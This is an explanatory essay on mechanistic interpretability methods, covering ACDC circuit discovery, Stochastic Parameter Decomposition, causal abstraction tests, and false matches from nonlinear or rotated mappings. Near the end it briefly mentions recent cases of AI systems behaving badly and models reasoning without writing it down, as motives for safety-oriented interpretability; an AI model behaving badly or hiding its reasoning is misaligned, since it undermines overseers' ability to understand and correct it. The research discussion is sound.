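GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its main components. A list of their effects on a single task would fill hundreds of pages and explain little, even if it were perfectly accurate. Researchers therefore usually turn the graded effects back into a yes-or-no classification of whether each connection belongs to the circuit.

Mueller thinks the right balance between brevity and completeness depends on the explanation's purpose. Editing or pruning a model may require only the components that directly affect its output, but predicting how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs also requires some of the steps that produce those components' activations.

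### Dropping small effects

An early method for automating the choice is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced. ACDC starts with the whole network, G, and works backwards from the output. At each component it patches the incoming connections one at a time with activations from a corrupted prompt, and checks how much the predictions change. If H is what remains of the network so far, ACDC deletes a connection when

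D(G ‖ H without the connection) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where D is the relative entropy between the two networks' predictions and τ is a cutoff that the researcher chooses. It then repeats the process at the next component. On the years task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The cost of a cutoff depends on how the effects are distributed. Suppose one connection has an effect of 1.0 and a hundred others have effects of 0.02 each, and that the effects simply add up to 3.0. A cutoff of 0.05 keeps only the large connection and discards two thirds of the total. Lowering the cutoff to 0.01 brings back all hundred small ones at once. A researcher could instead choose how many connections to keep:

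| Connections kept | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 26 | 50% |
| 51 | 67% |
| 101 | 100% |

But nothing in the network determines which 25 or 50 of the small connections to include. If two researchers each keep the large connection and a random 50 of the others, their circuits will preserve exactly the same fraction of the effect but will typically share only 26 of the 76 connections that appear in either one. This may partly explain why Méloux and colleagues found circuits that reproduced a small Llama model's answers about equally well but had little in common.

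In ACDC, the damage from each deletion also depends on what has already been deleted. Suppose the effects in the example are on the logit, the full network's output is 0.5, and τ is 0.005. Deleting the first small connection raises the relative entropy by only 0.00005. Deleting the 56th would raise it by just over 0.005, so ACDC deletes the first 55 small connections it tests and keeps the other 45, although all hundred are identical. Conmy and colleagues report one real case in which the order of testing changed their results.

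They tested ACDC at a range of cutoffs on circuits that other researchers had already mapped, and measured how many known connections it found and how many others it wrongly included. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a researcher can't use it to choose a cutoff for an unknown circuit. They also concluded that ACDC was not robust, since it failed in some settings. On two tiny networks with known programs, it did poorly when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly at any cutoff when the replacements were zeros. The cutoff presumably stopped mattering there because the unused connections had no effect. Using a cutoff is harmless when a clear gap separates the connections that matter from the rest.

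Some recent evidence suggests that many activations in large models may be safe to ignore. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes a result from the company Goodfire on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their units for each word. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9 per cent. In the worked example, by contrast, dropping the weakest 99 per cent of connections loses two thirds of the effect.

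This result is encouraging, but 8 per cent of a million activations is still 80,000. The loss is also an average over a lot of text, so a small rise could hide a complete failure on a rare kind of sentence. As testingthewaters points out, one reason to study these models is to anticipate problems in situations that nobody has tested.

### Causal importance between 0 and 1

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, keep the degrees for longer. Their method divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each layer's table of weights, W, as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

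W ≈ Σ U_c V_c^T

Each subcomponent c responds to one pattern in the incoming activations, V_c, and adds a fixed pattern, U_c, to the layer's output. For every input, it also has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which describes how far someone could weaken it without changing the network's output. To test a proposed importance, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0.3 can end up anywhere between 30 per cent and full strength, and one with an importance of 0 can disappear altogether. The method weakens all the subcomponents in this way at the same time, each by its own random amount, and the network should still give the same output.

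Measuring the importances directly would take too many runs, so a very small neural network for each subcomponent learns to predict its importance from how strongly it responds to the input. Training penalises any mismatch between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights, and any change in the output when the method weakens subcomponents. It also penalises every importance above 0 by an amount proportional to g^p, where the researcher chooses a positive p. Without this last penalty, training could set every importance to 1 and never weaken anything.

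Causal importance therefore differs from the size of an effect. If the output had to stay exactly the same, nearly every active subcomponent would have an importance of 1, however small its contribution. In practice, training permits small changes in the output if they allow lower importances, so the weight a researcher puts on the penalty on importance acts much like a cutoff.

The training settings can matter a lot when causes are redundant. In the OR gate h = 1 − max(0, 1 − a1 − a2), with both senders on and each sender's connection treated as a subcomponent, the output stays at 1 as long as the two multipliers add up to at least 1. The lowest safe importances are therefore any two that add up to 1. The penalty is smallest with importances of 0.5 and 0.5 if p is 2, but with 1 and 0 if p is 0.5. The same network therefore seems to have two partial causes under the first setting and a single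 cause under the second.

Random tests can also miss rare failures. If both importances fall to 0.4, only about one random test in 18 lowers the gate's output at all, and usually only slightly. In the worst case, with both senders at 0.4, the output drops to 0.8. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends the method with a search for the most damaging combinations and an additional penalty to encourage simpler explanations.

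Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models. An earlier method required researchers to decide in advance how many parts should be active for each input, but theirs did not. A mechanism may still consist of several subcomponents, possibly in different layers, so researchers have to decide which ones belong together. This was easy in the toy models because the mechanisms were already known, but in a language model researchers would again face the problem of choosing which parts to include.

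### A discrete algorithm in a continuous network

The best argument for a discrete explanation is that a continuous system can behave as if it were discrete. The voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, but engineers explain what the chip does in terms of 0s and 1s, and their predictions are nearly always right.

Causal abstraction gives a precise test of whether a simple algorithm describes a network in this way. Interventions on the network must have the same results as the matching interventions on the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the test with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which they do if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

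A simplified version of their network has four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1:

- p1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and p2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- q1 = max(0, x3 − x4) and q2 = max(0, x4 − x3)
- y = max(0, p1 + p2 − q1 − q2) + max(0, q1 + q2 − p1 − p2)

The network outputs "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is greater than 0. The algorithm has two intermediate yes-or-no variables, B1 for whether the first two objects match and B2 for whether the last two match. It outputs "yes" if B1 and B2 are the same. In the network, B1 corresponds to whether p1 and p2 are equal, and B2 to whether q1 and q2 are equal.

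An interchange intervention tests this correspondence by giving an intermediate variable the value it would have on a different input. It is activation patching, except that the researcher also makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no" in both the network and the algorithm. With inputs 0, 1, 0, 0, the first pair does not match, so p1 is 0 and p2 is 1. Copying these two values into the first run makes y equal to 0, which changes the network's answer to "yes". In the algorithm, changing B1 from "match" to "no match" also changes the answer to "yes".

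If every such test succeeds, a binary account of causation applies to the algorithm without a cutoff. Changing B1 always reverses the answer, so its value is a but-for cause of the answer on every input. But the algorithm matches the network only for values that the inputs can produce. If someone sets p2 to 0.5 in the first run, the algorithm predicts "yes" because p1 and p2 differ, but y is 0.5 and the network answers "no".

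In trained networks, a variable such as B1 rarely has its own set of units, so researchers often use distributed alignment search, which looks for the variable in a combination of activations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains that this method leaves the network unchanged and learns a rotation of a layer's activations, so that interchange interventions on a few of the new coordinates produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. With two units, this is like plotting their activations on a graph and turning the axes until one of them lines up with the variable. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers found the matching algorithm in a network trained on this task, but only after such a rotation.

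The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. With only two possible answers, guessing would score about 50 per cent.

### When the match is only approximate

Exact matches are rare outside examples like this one. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, consider El Niño, a climate pattern in the Pacific. A detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many locations, while a simple one has a single variable for the wind pattern and another for the temperature pattern. A scientist can predict the result of changing the wind by running the detailed model and summarising the outcome, or by summarising the change and running the simple model. If both methods always give the same answer, the simple model is an exact abstraction. The El Niño model's predictions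 were only approximately right, and Beckers and colleagues extend the definition to cover such cases.

They also restrict which interventions count, because many changes to the detailed model have no equivalent in the simple one. Some high-level interventions may not make sense either, such as changing a gas's temperature while keeping its pressure and volume constant. For simplicity, they assume that every variable has finitely many values, so the definition needs some adaptation to cover real-valued activations.

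Under approximate abstraction, the explanation is still all-or-nothing (B1 is either "match" or "no match"), but how well it fits a network is a matter of degree. Interchange intervention accuracy is one measure of fit, though it reflects only how many failures there are, not how large they are or where they occur. A score of 96 per cent could mean that a network occasionally goes wrong on all kinds of objects, or that it always goes wrong on one kind that makes up 4 per cent of the tests.

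We can always make an algorithm fit better by adding the exceptions to it, but this makes it more complicated. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the matching algorithm except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An algorithm that included this exception would describe the network perfectly. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network gives the wrong answer because it misrepresents the pair as matching. This is a good reason to accept an imperfect explanation when there are few exceptions, but it is less convincing when there are thousands, because the theory itself may be bad.

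*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can agree under every corresponding intervention, and that this agreement still does not show where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network. Constructive abstraction, a stricter definition, requires each of the algorithm's variables to have its own separate group of network variables.

### Mappings that can fit anything

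A high score is also only as informative as the mapping behind it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers allow arbitrarily complicated mappings between activations and variables, almost any network matches any algorithm for the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of written text.
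- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, such a mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Because a layer's activations identify the input, the mapping can compute what the algorithm would output after an intervention. It can then produce activations that make the network give this output, whether or not the network computes anything like the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples.

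The assumptions are fairly mild but not always true. Some language models may be unable to produce every output, and the argument that layers preserve all information is based on exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

Their experiments show that a computer can learn such mappings in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, they trained a small three-layer network and looked for the algorithm with rotations and with more complicated nonlinear mappings. With rotations, the accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the variables exist only in the earlier layers. With nonlinear mappings, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Nonlinear mappings even reached more than 80 per cent on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. (They did not succeed with every algorithm. One that simply copied the first object stayed at about 50 per cent,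 apparently because the mapping was too small.)

They also tested Pythia language models on the names task. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but the algorithm could be matched to smaller ones too. When the models had random weights, the match was 100 per cent at every size. These results go further than the proof, which covers only networks that solve the task.

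If a method finds the same algorithm in a trained network and a random one, we learn little about training from the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a similar problem in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions. The interpretability paper recommends testing explanations against explicit alternatives. An obvious first check is to run the same search on a random network.

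One reply is that a genuine explanation should also work on new cases. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction offer the best way to approach questions about which mappings to allow. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem earlier, arguing that with loose enough rules, almost any physical object would count as running a computer program. But treating a wall as if it runs a program doesn't help anyone predict what the program will do next.

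An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The nonlinear mapping's accuracy was low when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. Its high scores came from new prompts with familiar names, so the usual test on held-out examples was not strict enough.

Another reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most complicated mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify this intuition. If a network stores a variable in a nonlinear way, a rotation will miss it.

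Simple mappings can also produce false explanations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man (−1) or a woman (1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output. Suppose another direction in the same layer makes the model predict a plural verb when its value is above 0, and its value is −0.5. A rotation can combine the two into a diagonal direction. Copying the diagonal value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both numbers by 1. The second rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model predicts "are" instead of "is". The experiment seems to show that gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the gender neuron has no effect on the verb.

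They found false features of this kind in two real models, using rotations followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the method made a person's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found a variable that appeared to carry the 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. This result was more worrying because other researchers had suggested that models might really use such a variable. But removing the two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly depended on them. Sutter and colleagues note that backup components could have hidden some of the damage.

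They also moved activations to many points across the two coordinates and recorded the output at each. For a genuine feature, the natural activations lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. For the false features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. They conclude that agreement under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even when the mappings are linear.

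### How complete an explanation has to be

Some of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making complete explanations their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team previously aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work likely to improve safety within 18 months. It is also studying models at different levels of abstraction.

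Besides difficulty, Lindsey cites the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down, and recent cases in which AI systems behaved badly. Investigators of such cases often want to know why a model acted as it did on one occasion. This is a question about token causation, and they may be able to answer it by identifying a few large causes, even if most of the network remains unexplained.

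In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is more optimistic about detailed explanations. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because the last layer of one image model seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata attributes this difficulty to the model's design and weak tools, and reports that with ordinary design improvements, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

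If this is right, researchers may be able to study a network without first learning complicated mappings, which would avoid some of the false matches that Sutter and colleagues found. But a model with a million understandable neurons still has too many for anyone to read about, so researchers would still have to shorten the explanation by choosing which neurons to leave out.
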